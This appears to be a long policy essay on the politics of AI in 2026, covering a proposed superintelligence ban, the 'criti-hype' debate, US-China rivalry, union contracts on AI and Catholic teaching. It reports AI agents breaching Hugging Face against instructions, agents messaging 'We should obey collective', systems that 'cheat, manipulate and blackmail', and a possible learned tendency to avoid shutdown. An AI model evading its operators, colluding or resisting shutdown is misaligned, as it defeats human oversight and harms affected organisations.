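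Greg Casar talks mostly about control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, Casar complained that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Food trucks need permits because anyone can see how they might poison people, so this argument is much easier to make to voters than one about the internal workings of neural networks.

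### How they came to fear superintelligence

The right needed little persuading, because conservatives who already believed that transhumanists want to create something greater than people could take safety researchers' warnings about superintelligence as confirmation. Allen interviewed Nate Soares, a safety researcher and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bannon and Beck signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025, as did Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early adviser to Trump (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*).

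Bannon is careful about how far he goes. "We're not doomers," he said in September 2026, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). People can support a ban without estimating the chance of extinction.

Sanders came to the subject through scientists. In late 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told him that it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. In his *Guardian* article, Sanders raised the possibility of losing control of AI last, after questions about jobs, privacy, friendship, electricity and war. In February he told the Senate that he had failed physics at college and was passing on what experts had told him. He also met Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, and later brought Chinese and American scientists to the Capitol. Common Dreams reported that in September he held a Senate briefing with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher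 who has written about how AI might take over.

By then Sanders and Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The summer's incidents gave them much better material than Hinton's predictions had, and their announcement quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". Sanders could also describe loss of control as a familiar injustice, in which a few rich people take the profits and everyone else shares the danger.

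### The quarrel over "criti-hype"

Many on the left think Sanders has fallen for a sales pitch. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, applied the term to extinction warnings in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026).

Seymour argues that a product powerful enough to end the world sounds worth enormous investment. The warning also gives developers an excuse to race, because conscientious ones can say they must build AI before reckless ones do. He accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers whose warnings started the September debate, are sincere, but he thinks they misunderstand their own machines. A thermostat acts as if it wanted a warm room, but the purpose belongs to the people who made it,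 and Seymour considers a language model no different. Researchers may say a model has goals because this helps them predict its behaviour. In his view, people who predict extinction mistake that useful description for a real cause inside the machine, one that would generate further goals such as self-preservation.

He interprets the Hugging Face breach in the same way. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarizes his argument that engineers had connected the models to tools and loosened the restrictions, so the programs did what people had set them up to do. Meanwhile, Seymour says, employers use the threat of automation to hold down wages, and criminals use poorly protected systems for fraud and blackmail.

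Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* questions why the media trusted the insiders so readily and cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed". Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had argued in Scientific American in 2023 that the real dangers were existing ones, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and fake pornography.

Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, fears a financial crash. Eight technology companies make up nearly 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500. He expects the largest of them to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, increasingly with borrowed money. Many of the loans are due within a few years, so a crash could come even if AI transforms the economy, if it does so more slowly than lenders hoped.

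The socialist writer Leigh Phillips replied to these critics in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). He concedes that earlier prophecies of doom failed, from overpopulation to the fear that nanotechnology would turn the world into "grey goo". But he points out that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" isn't that wolves don't exist. Many of those who want stronger precautions have no AI to sell, including independent academics, the governor of the Bank of England and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Phillips thinks a person can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still conclude that it is far more dangerous than the critics admit. He wants unions and the state to confront the industry together.

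Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Jacobin, 2026) likewise argues that managing the risks means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticizes left-wing writers for assuming that describing AI as a word-guessing program settles what it can do.

Seymour gives a good reason to check the companies' claims, but not to reject them, since a company can profit from warning about a real danger. His point about goals also doesn't show that the systems are safe. A heat-seeking missile is dangerous without wanting anything. OpenAI's agents reached the internet although people had told them not to, and this was no better for Hugging Face if the agents wanted nothing.

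The thermostat comparison is a stronger objection to the prediction that AI systems will try to preserve themselves and gather power. Safety researchers reply that almost any long task is easier to finish if nobody switches the system off, so a system trained to finish tasks may learn to avoid shutdown. The system wouldn't need to be conscious to do this, but researchers have to test how strongly real systems show the tendency. Seymour's best point is that people loosened the restrictions, and a headline about AI "escaping" can hide their responsibility.

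The theory that warnings of doom help sell AI fits the past better than it fits 2026. Fear of unsafe AI helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015, as Seymour says. But Sanders and Casar want to ban the product the companies most want to build, and the industry has spent heavily against politicians who propose much milder rules.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether headlines about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments didn't test whether senators with limited time would neglect wage theft to discuss extinction.

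The critics' weakest claims are about what AI can do. Scherer cites a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers by 19 per cent, but the tools have improved greatly since then. Seymour argues that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is hype, partly because it drew on work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI disputes that account of the credit, and a computer has checked its proof. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a harder version, which the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Scherer's warning about a crash still stands, because a technology can transform society and still ruin many of its investors, as railways did in the nineteenth century.

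In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic takes superintelligence seriously but thinks faulty AI is already dangerous enough. He cites a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot in spring 2026 to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot made up components for nuclear weapons, and aircraft had taken off for an operation to board the ship before officials discovered the mistake. People had the authority to check the analyst's report all along but almost used it too late.

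In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix argues that hardly any problem would be solved if all the hype disappeared, because the trouble lies in the political projects that AI serves. Critics of the industry, including socialists who believe that AI works very well, could use this argument however capable AI becomes.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Pro-Human Assembly met in a Washington hotel a week after Coxon resigned and days after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. The day before it opened, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Alarm about AI had already spread beyond the populists. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, had accused the companies of racing blindly to "build a death machine first".

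Nearly 300 people heard Sanders speak, by NPR's count. The institute's figure of more than 650 presumably covers the whole event. Bannon went on stage directly after Sanders.

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame | A handful of the richest people in the world, helped by a Congress "asleep at the wheel" and an ignorant president | Arrogant technology "oligarchs" who have money and power but not the public's trust |
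| What to do at home | Ban superintelligence, halt new data centres, share AI wealth through a public fund | Restrict the companies, after cutting off China |
| What to do about China | Trump and Xi Jinping should agree a treaty to pause advanced AI | "Quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party: no chips, no shared technology, no Chinese nationals in American laboratories |

The two men sounded most alike when they attacked the money and power of the owners of AI companies. Sanders told AI executives to stop pouring money into super PACs. Both men have also supported some form of ban on superintelligence.

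The disagreement over China would be hard to settle by compromise. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which his office published in May, Sanders said he wanted the talks between Trump and Xi to lead to scientists from both countries sharing technical information and agreeing on "redlines" for dangerous AI behaviour. Bannon wants Chinese researchers to leave American laboratories and American universities to stop training Chinese students in technology. The New Republic described a rather awkward silence during this part of his speech.

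Bannon and Sanders also mean different things by "the people", though both demand popular control. Bannon speaks for American citizens and counts the Chinese state among their enemies. Sanders says that the American people and people throughout the world must decide the future of AI, so only his version gives a British or Kenyan worker a claim to a say.

Casar won vigorous applause for proposing to ban AI too powerful for people to control, but other speakers wanted less. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt and then asked for "a long sequence of small correct decisions". The next day Elizabeth Warren, a senator well to the left of her party's centre, backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

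### The Republican split and the race with China

Trump also claims to speak for ordinary people, and his administration has led the Republicans who oppose restraints on AI. In November 2025 he called the AI boom a "Growth Engine" that state rules threatened to undermine, and demanded a single federal standard. A month earlier David Sacks, then the White House's leading AI official, had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering", and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had dismissed existential risk. In *Luddite's lament* (2025), James Pethokoukis, a conservative who writes in favour of faster growth, contrasted Hawley's speech with the senator's 2019 call for innovation on the scale of the Moon landing.

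Allen's opponent in Dallas was Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data and defence company Palantir. But Hawley's side has influential allies too. In 2026 he made his case at a gala held by American Compass, a think tank with close ties to Vice President Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

Some conservatives suspect that outsiders planted the fear of AI among them. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses "doomsayers" of building a fake grassroots movement and treats the recruitment of Allen as their cleverest move. Organisers with money did give Allen a new platform, but he did not get his opinion from them. According to Spitfire News, he had spent five years talking to Bannon about transhumanism before he left the podcast.

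The administration's most important argument is that restraint would give China the lead. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another nation "set the global standard", Pekingnology reports. A Chinese government with the strongest AI could use it for surveillance, cyberattacks and war, and American voters would have no say. Rules that bound only American companies might leave the most powerful systems with the least accountable owner. The argument is a serious one for people who fear concentrated power, because the Chinese Communist Party already has more of it than any company.

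The argument assumes that Chinese developers are close enough to take the lead, that Beijing would refuse to slow down too, and that the activity America restrains matters to national power. The first assumption is plausible, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones.

DeSantis disputes the assumption about national power. In December 2025 he said that making chatbots for children is "not beating China", and that China doesn't allow its own children to suffer the same harms. This is a good reply to anyone who cites competition with China as a reason to oppose age checks, labels or safety tests for companion bots. It doesn't answer that argument for the most capable models, which matter for hacking and weapons.

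Sanders disputes that a lead in AI is worth having. He told the Senate that the first country to build an AI that destroys the planet would have won a race nobody should win. Whether this persuades people depends on whether they think loss of control or Chinese domination is the larger danger. Those who consider loss of control unlikely and Chinese domination fairly likely have good reason to keep racing.

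A treaty would avoid that choice if China agreed to one and kept to it. Two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, took part in Sanders's event at the Capitol, where Zeng agreed that the dangers were serious. That is some evidence of shared concern, but two scholars can't commit their government, and a treaty would also require each country to inspect the other's largest computing sites.

Bannon wants to widen the American lead first, so that the country can regulate without losing it. This is conceivable because the supply of advanced chips is so concentrated. However, the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and Chinese developers have stayed close behind. Cutting off all contact with China would also make a treaty harder to negotiate. Sanders and Casar accept part of Bannon's method, since their announcement lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence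 abroad.

By November Trump had dropped his claim that there was nothing to guard against. He said "I don't mind guardrails", but he still objected to any that would leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

### An alliance against the companies

Robert Reich, Bill Clinton's labour secretary, argued in Common Dreams that anger at a rigged system is the strongest force in American politics and that AI has become "Exhibit A". If he is right, Sanders and Bannon have a shared opponent that could keep them in contact for years. But Savage Minds' *AI Populism is Coming* warns that politicians can denounce billionaires and then legislate for them, so their votes will be much better evidence of commitment than their speeches.

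Trade policy provides a precedent. In 1993 the left-wing consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the nationalist conservative Pat Buchanan both campaigned against NAFTA, the free-trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and lost. Four years later a similar mix of union-aligned Democrats and nationalist Republicans denied President Clinton the special authority he wanted to negotiate more trade agreements. They never agreed on a trade policy of their own, but they didn't need one to block his request.

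AI's critics on the right and left can work in the same way when the industry asks Congress for something, such as a bailout or a law that blocks state rules. They can probably also pass some laws together on chatbots and children, where Hawley's lawsuits and Sanders's suspicion of the companies support similar policies. Both sides want a ban on superintelligence, but agreeing on one is harder because somebody has to enforce it. Sanders and Casar would give that job to a new federal agency, whereas Bannon in 2017 described one of the Trump administration's main aims as the "deconstruction of the administrative state".

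## Trade unions

A union with a contract can enforce a rule about AI today, although only against its own members' employer, whereas a ban on superintelligence would need a new law and somebody to enforce it. Unions also use "human control" to mean control by the people who do the work. They want to limit the power of the manager who approves a dismissal that a computer program recommended, and of the executive who bought the program, even though both are human.

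### The AFL-CIO's eight priorities

The AFL-CIO, the American union federation, set out this view in *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers*, published on 15 October 2025. The federation then represented 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers, according to its launch announcement.

| Priority | What the federation wants |
|---|---|
| Labour rights and bargaining | Negotiation over new technology; notice of job cuts; income support; no AI surveillance of union organising |
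| Guardrails at work | Human review of automated decisions; a right to appeal; consent to data collection; protection for whistleblowers |
| Copyright | Consent and payment before companies train AI on creative work |
| Training | Apprenticeships and joint programmes with employers instead of quick courses |
| Worker voice in research | A place for unions in publicly funded AI research |
| Transparency and accountability | Plain explanations; a right to override AI; liability and fines for harm |
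| Government purchasing | No public money for unsafe systems; negotiation with staff before agencies adopt AI |
| Civil rights and democracy | A bar on discriminatory systems; penalties for using AI to undermine elections |

The federation wants a person to review automated decisions and workers to be able to appeal decisions on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. If a warehouse program marks down a packer for an unusually slow hour, a supervisor who sees only the score will probably confirm it. If the packer can appeal, she can explain that the conveyor belt jammed. The right to appeal may help her more than the review, because it adds information the program never had.

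The right to override AI matters most in jobs where a mistake can kill someone. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse and union representative in California, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023 that a program had flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the program was wrong, because the patient's leukaemia explained the result that triggered the alert. But hospital rules required her to draw blood unless a doctor agreed to overrule the alert, and she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong, so she drew the blood.

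Under the AFL-CIO's principle, Beebe could have followed her own judgment without fear of punishment. But nurses make mistakes too, and sepsis can kill quickly. As the programs improve, a larger share of overrides will probably be errors. Hospitals could test this by recording what happens to patients after each override, which would be better evidence than the confidence of the nurse or the software company.

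Unions demand to bargain before an employer introduces AI largely because, once a company has bought a system and reorganised the work around it, they can do little more than negotiate severance pay. American law obliges private employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but not over every business decision. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons, only over the effects on its workers. Employers can try to argue that the same rule applies to buying AI.

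Public employers call AI a "management right" in order to limit bargaining, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution submitted to the August convention of AFSCME, the main union for state and local government workers. The resolution calls on the union to insist that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining, which employers can't refuse to discuss.

### How a demand becomes binding

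The first union contract for journalists at the news organisation Politico, ratified in 2024, required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI that would materially change their jobs or could lead to layoffs. It also required human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering. Politico then launched two AI products without meeting these terms. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other wrote reports for paying subscribers.

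The union took the dispute to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both sides agree to accept, and won. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that the arbitrator found factual errors in the summaries, which nobody had edited, and "glaring errors" in the reports. He concluded that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

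The word "yet" limits that part of the ruling, because a more accurate system might pass the same test. The finding about notice should last longer, since Politico would have broken its promise to bargain even if every summary had been perfect. But the union announced the decision in December 2025, more than a year after the convention, so an employer willing to lose an arbitration can use a tool for a long time before a ruling.

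A contract protects only the people it covers, so unions also ask legislators for laws that cover everyone, but these have been harder to win. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. When he later issued an executive order on AI, Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, told Axios that it was "just more research". Narrower laws pass more easily. In 2025 Oregon barred AI systems from calling themselves nurses, but that law gives a nurse like Beebe no right to overrule an AI system.

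European unions have relied more on legislation. In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, published a draft bill on AI at work. It would require employers to consult staff before using AI for important decisions about them, and give workers a right to an explanation and to human review. The bill is still a proposal, but the European Union has enacted a similar rule for people who work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers. Its platform work directive, for which the European Trade Union Confederation campaigned, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive covers app couriers across the EU, whereas an American union contract covers only workplaces where a union has won the right to bargain.

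### What the Hollywood writers won

The Writers Guild of America bargains with an alliance of the main studios over one contract for film and television writers. In 2023 it demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that AI output not count as source material, and that studios not train AI on its members' work, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The studios thought it too early to bargain over AI and wanted to wait until 2026, Fortune (2023) reported. The writers went on strike on 2 May.

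The clause they won protects writers' pay and credit. Writers earn less for rewriting a script than for creating one, and writing credits affect later payments when a film or programme is shown again. A studio could therefore have used a chatbot to produce a poor screenplay, hired a writer to rewrite it at the lower rate, and denied the writer full credit. The contract prevents this by providing that AI is not a writer and that its text is not literary material, so the person who rewrites the chatbot's screenplay counts as its first writer and gets the pay and credit of one.

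The guild's *Know Your Rights* lists the other protections. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and it must disclose any AI-generated material it hands over. A writer may choose to use AI if the studio consents.

The contract lets studios generate scripts, but it removes the saving they would have made by treating a person as the machine's assistant. They can still use AI where it helps without cutting anyone's pay. Writers won much less on training. The 2023 contract did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned, and the guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or other laws forbade it.

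The writers' strike lasted 148 days. Members then approved the deal by 8,435 votes to 90, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WGA members easily ratify new contract to end 148-day strike* (2023). Camera crews, caterers and drivers also lost work, but had no vote on the deal. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Hollywood is the backbone of L.A.'s economy* (2023) cites an estimate that the writers' strike and the overlapping actors' strike had cost California about $5 billion. Because the writers also won bonuses for popular streaming programmes and minimum staffing in television, nobody can say how much of that cost was due to the AI clause alone.

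The studios seem to have followed the clause. By 2025 the guild had met with every major studio and seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate scripts or assigning writers to work on AI-generated material, according to its magazine, Written By. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because the guild depends on what studios disclose and what members notice. The studios may also have avoided these uses because the tools were not yet good enough.

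The writers got their next contract, which took effect in May 2026, without a strike. It keeps the 2023 protections and adds a duty to tell the guild when a studio licenses scripts for AI training. Under the memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026), that duty applies only if the studio sells the licence to an unaffiliated company that will use the scripts to train a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trained a private model on its own archive would not have to give notice under this clause. When the duty does apply, the guild can ask for a meeting to discuss payment, "if any".

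AI competed with other priorities in the negotiations. The WGA's summary of the deal describes the health fund as a key focus, and the union secured at least $321 million in additional contributions to it. The contract also runs for four years instead of the usual three, which is a long time in AI. Until May 2030, the guild has a right to regular meetings about the studios' plans but no general right to reopen the terms. WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) reports that members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456.

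### Actors and synthetic performers

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, faced a different problem, which was that studios can now generate performers who resemble no particular person. Many people expected the union to propose that producers who used one pay what a human actor would have earned into a fund. People in Hollywood called this the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. The studios refused, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*.

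The studios agreed in 2026 not to put a synthetic performer in a role that a union member could play unless it brings "significant additional value". A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain. If they don't agree, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned for the part.

Neither side defined "significant additional value", so the first few arbitrations will matter more than the wording. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, considers the uncertainty useful because a studio can't know how an arbitrator will rule. He expects the process to take about a month, which would disrupt a shooting schedule. This should deter a producer who hopes to save a modest amount on a minor role, but the deterrent will be much weaker if synthetic actors become so cheap that a studio can accept the delay and still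 save millions.

The directors also gained from the 2026 round. Their contract confirms their creative authority over AI-generated footage, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by the employers' law firm Jackson Lewis.

### Drivers

The Teamsters, a union with many truck and delivery drivers, want every robotaxi and self-driving truck to carry a human "safety operator". Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, said that the whole value of a robotaxi to its maker comes from getting rid of the driver (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*). "We get to decide how we want to develop and implement this technology," he said.

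The companies reply that human drivers kill and injure too many people. Chris Urmson, the chief executive of the self-driving truck company Aurora, calls trucking "a very dangerous job" and says the union's campaign is misguided. If automated trucks crash less often than human drivers do, a rule that keeps them off the road will lead to more deaths, including among truckers. A person who sits for hours in a vehicle that almost never needs help may also react too slowly when it does.

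California's legislature voted in 2023 and 2024 to require human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill both times. The safety argument for a human operator is strongest while self-driving vehicles are new and their failures unfamiliar, and it should weaken if their record stays good. A good record wouldn't weaken the argument about jobs, but that argument supports severance pay or retraining at least as well as it supports an attendant in every cab.

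Such wins are easier in a single contract, where an employer can trade an AI clause for something it wants, than in a legislature, where the Teamsters must defeat Tesla, Waymo and the other companies outright.

### The June 2026 convention

Delegates from the AFL-CIO's 65 unions met in Minneapolis in June 2026 under a banner reading "AI should work for us". Jamie Brown, president of National Nurses United, told them that billionaires wanted to de-skill and replace workers. The delegates easily passed *Resolution 7* (2026), promising to stop "Big Tech billionaires from recklessly unleashing untested and potentially dangerous technologies". They wanted working people to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI, which goes further than a right to be consulted.

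The resolution ended its section on AI with an ultimatum to politicians, who could stand with "Big Tech's drive to maximize profits at all cost" or with working people who want careful technological change, but not both. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that the AFL-CIO did not invite possible presidential candidates, to avoid making the event too political. Its president, Liz Shuler, nevertheless told Axios there had been "a dearth of leadership" among elected officials.

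The federation has avoided the choice on data centres. A few pages after the ultimatum, the same resolution welcomes "responsible data center growth" and says that data centres and their suppliers already employ tens of thousands of union members. It demands union labour throughout and calls for operators to pay a fair share of taxes, energy and water costs. The companies need these buildings to develop the AI that the delegates had just called dangerous, though union leaders could reasonably answer that they oppose how the companies behave, not the industry.

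### The split over data centres

For some construction unions, data centres are now the largest source of work. They account for at least 40 per cent of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of those worked by Local 26 of the electrical workers' union around Washington, officials told AP in May 2026. Local 154 of the Boilermakers, in south-western Pennsylvania, had recruited no apprentices for four years, but was assembling a class of more than 200 because data centres need power stations.

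The electrical workers' union, the IBEW, asks members to lobby Congress against bans on data centre construction and gives them text to post on social media. Building unions also lobbied against Maine's proposed moratorium, which its governor vetoed. In September 2026 the electricians' and plumbers' unions joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) described the group's aim as creating standards and guardrails with governments. *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026) described its first job as stopping states from blocking data centres. Both may be accurate, since standards are a common alternative to a ban.

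National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support the national moratorium that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* reports that Brown called the growth of AI data centres a public health, environmental and workers' rights crisis. Shuler wants guardrails but rejects a moratorium. Sanders's chief political adviser, Faiz Shakir, objects that short-term construction work does not make up for losing many long-term jobs.

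These positions follow members' interests closely. An electrician may earn a good living from a building whose computers later take over an office worker's job, and neither can bargain for the other. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at a Cornell University centre in Buffalo, told Bomey that labour has no single voice: "One loses, the other might gain."

Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' union, argues that refusing to build data centres would achieve nothing because they "would still be getting built". This is plausible because, although his members work on more than 90 per cent of American data centre projects by the union's count, they share those sites with many non-union workers. A contractors' association told AP that roughly a third of commercial construction labour is unionised and that the share is probably similar at data centres.

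Still, a trade that is present on nine projects out of ten can at least delay them. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that construction unions could use this position to make demands of the AI companies on safety, job protection and profit sharing. But since 1947 federal law has barred most secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one employer to influence another, and the agreements that cover big construction projects usually forbid strikes until the work is finished. A union would therefore have to win such terms before its members started building, and be willing to give up the jobs if the companies refused.

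Stephen Lerner, who helped lead the Justice for Janitors organising campaign, thinks the building trades are misjudging even their own interests. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he notes that 80 per cent of American construction workers belonged to unions at the end of the Second World War, compared with 11 per cent now. He blames part of the decline on very large projects. In the 1970s and 1980s, union members in Washington moved to well-paid work on the city's new Metro, non-union firms took over their ordinary jobs, and the unions never won those jobs back. He expects data centres to have the same effect.

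Lerner's history is a good reason for the trades to keep organising housebuilders and small contractors during the boom. It is a weaker reason to oppose the data centres, because a union that turned down the work would lose those jobs immediately and might not win back the others. Local 26 is most at risk from depending on data centre work, because a sudden halt to construction would cut its members' hours by half.

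AI companies also pay for union programmes. The American Federation of Teachers, which signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, is creating a training centre in New York with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, says this will put teachers "in the driver's seat". The union's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* opposes technology that concentrates wealth and power in a few corporations. Lois Weiner, a teacher union activist, told Truthout that leaders had made the arrangement with the companies without an informed debate among members. The money doesn't show that the companies bought the union's opinions, and Weingarten has continued to campaign for regulation. But teachers who learn about AI in a centre funded by its makers may hear less about when not to use it.

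### What unions add to the coalition

Unions bring the coalition millions of members, and they have legal powers that other groups with large memberships, such as churches, lack. American law protects the right to strike and requires an employer to give a union the information it needs to enforce its contract. A nurses' union may therefore be able to compel a hospital to disclose how it uses AI, while a pastor can only ask. Union contracts are also binding, unlike the Declaration's 33 principles. A clause covering about 270 journalists at Politico led to a ruling against their employer.

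Unions can protect only some workers. They represent about a tenth of American workers, according to *AFL-CIO lays out most ambitious union organizing targets ever* in People's World. Contracts also protect people who already have jobs much better than people who are looking for one. If a company introduces AI and stops hiring graduates, it has dismissed nobody, and there may be no grievance to file.

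Unions focus on work, so their demands also omit some of the largest dangers that other members of the coalition fear. The AFL-CIO's eight priorities include nothing on superintelligence, engineered weapons or AI systems that escape their operators. When the AFL-CIO launched its principles, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". AFSCME's drafters noted that AI systems had been found to "cheat, manipulate and blackmail". But neither remark led to a demand about how laboratories build or test their models. A nurse's right to overrule a sepsis alert would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

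Union demands may help guard against an AI-enabled coup, a danger that Tom Davidson and his colleagues warn about but union leaders rarely discuss. AFSCME opposes letting AI decide people's rights or eliminate public jobs, mainly to protect public services and the staff who provide them. If it succeeds, the government will also keep employees who can refuse an illegal order.

All of this depends on employers still needing the workers. The writers could stay out for 148 days because the studios had no other good source of scripts. SAG-AFTRA saw that AI could weaken strikes and won a rule in 2026 that forbids producers to replace a striking actor with a digital replica, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Few other unions have a similar rule. Nurses and plumbers do physical work that AI can't yet do, so they will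 probably keep the power to strike for longer than writers, whose contract comes up for renewal in 2030.

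## Religious bodies

Christian and Jewish teachers hold that a person's worth comes from God, not from what the person produces. The main religious argument about AI would therefore still apply if machines outperformed workers at everything, whereas unions would lose their leverage because employers would no longer need workers.

### The Catholic argument

Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026. An encyclical is a letter from a pope to the whole Church and carries more authority than a document from a Vatican office. He chose the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII responded to the misery of factory workers. Leo XIII defended private property against socialists but insisted that employers owe workers a living wage and that workers may form associations. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica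 Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), his speech at the launch on 25 May, Leo XIV called AI a transformation of similar size, "with perhaps even greater consequences".

His economic argument rests on two older doctrines. One is the universal destination of goods, the teaching that God meant the earth's goods for everybody. People may own things privately, but ownership must also serve others. If a drought leaves one farmer with the only working well, the farmer still owns it but may not let the neighbours die of thirst. In paragraph 67 Leo extends this teaching to algorithms and data. Later in the encyclical he adds that justice now depends partly on access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical treatment, knowledge and tools.

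This complaint is broader than the anti-monopoly one. Seven or eight AI companies could compete hard, keep prices low for Americans and still fail Leo's test if their products did nothing for poor countries. But the doctrine could also help the companies. If data are in some sense meant for everyone, a developer might claim a right to train on a novelist's books without asking, a practice the AFL-CIO wants to forbid. Leo's principle avoids this result only if it also applies to the finished model, so that a company owes something in return to the millions of people whose writing it used.

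Subsidiarity is the principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself, and should help the smaller one when it can't cope. Pius XI gave the classic statement of it in 1931, with the state chiefly in mind, and American conservatives have often cited it against federal programmes. In paragraphs 71 and 72, Leo applies it to technology companies, which he treats as the new "highest level". If a school has reorganised its lessons around a chatbot, for example, the supplier may change how it answers children without giving the teachers or parents a say. Under subsidiarity, the teachers and parents have a claim to decide, even if the new version is better.

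Leo also wants effective international institutions to oversee AI. This is consistent with subsidiarity, since no town or small country can inspect the world's largest computing sites. But an institution strong enough to inspect them would be a new highest level of authority, with the dangers that critics of a licensing agency or treaty body describe. Subsidiarity is a reason to give such a body a narrow task, but it doesn't show how to keep the task narrow once the body has inspectors and a budget.

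Leo warns that work risks losing its human and relational value when efficiency becomes the main criterion, according to the summary in *Magnifica Humanitas* from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department for social questions. John Paul II argued in 1981 that work matters chiefly for how it develops the worker. Sanders and Hawley also value work for more than the pay.

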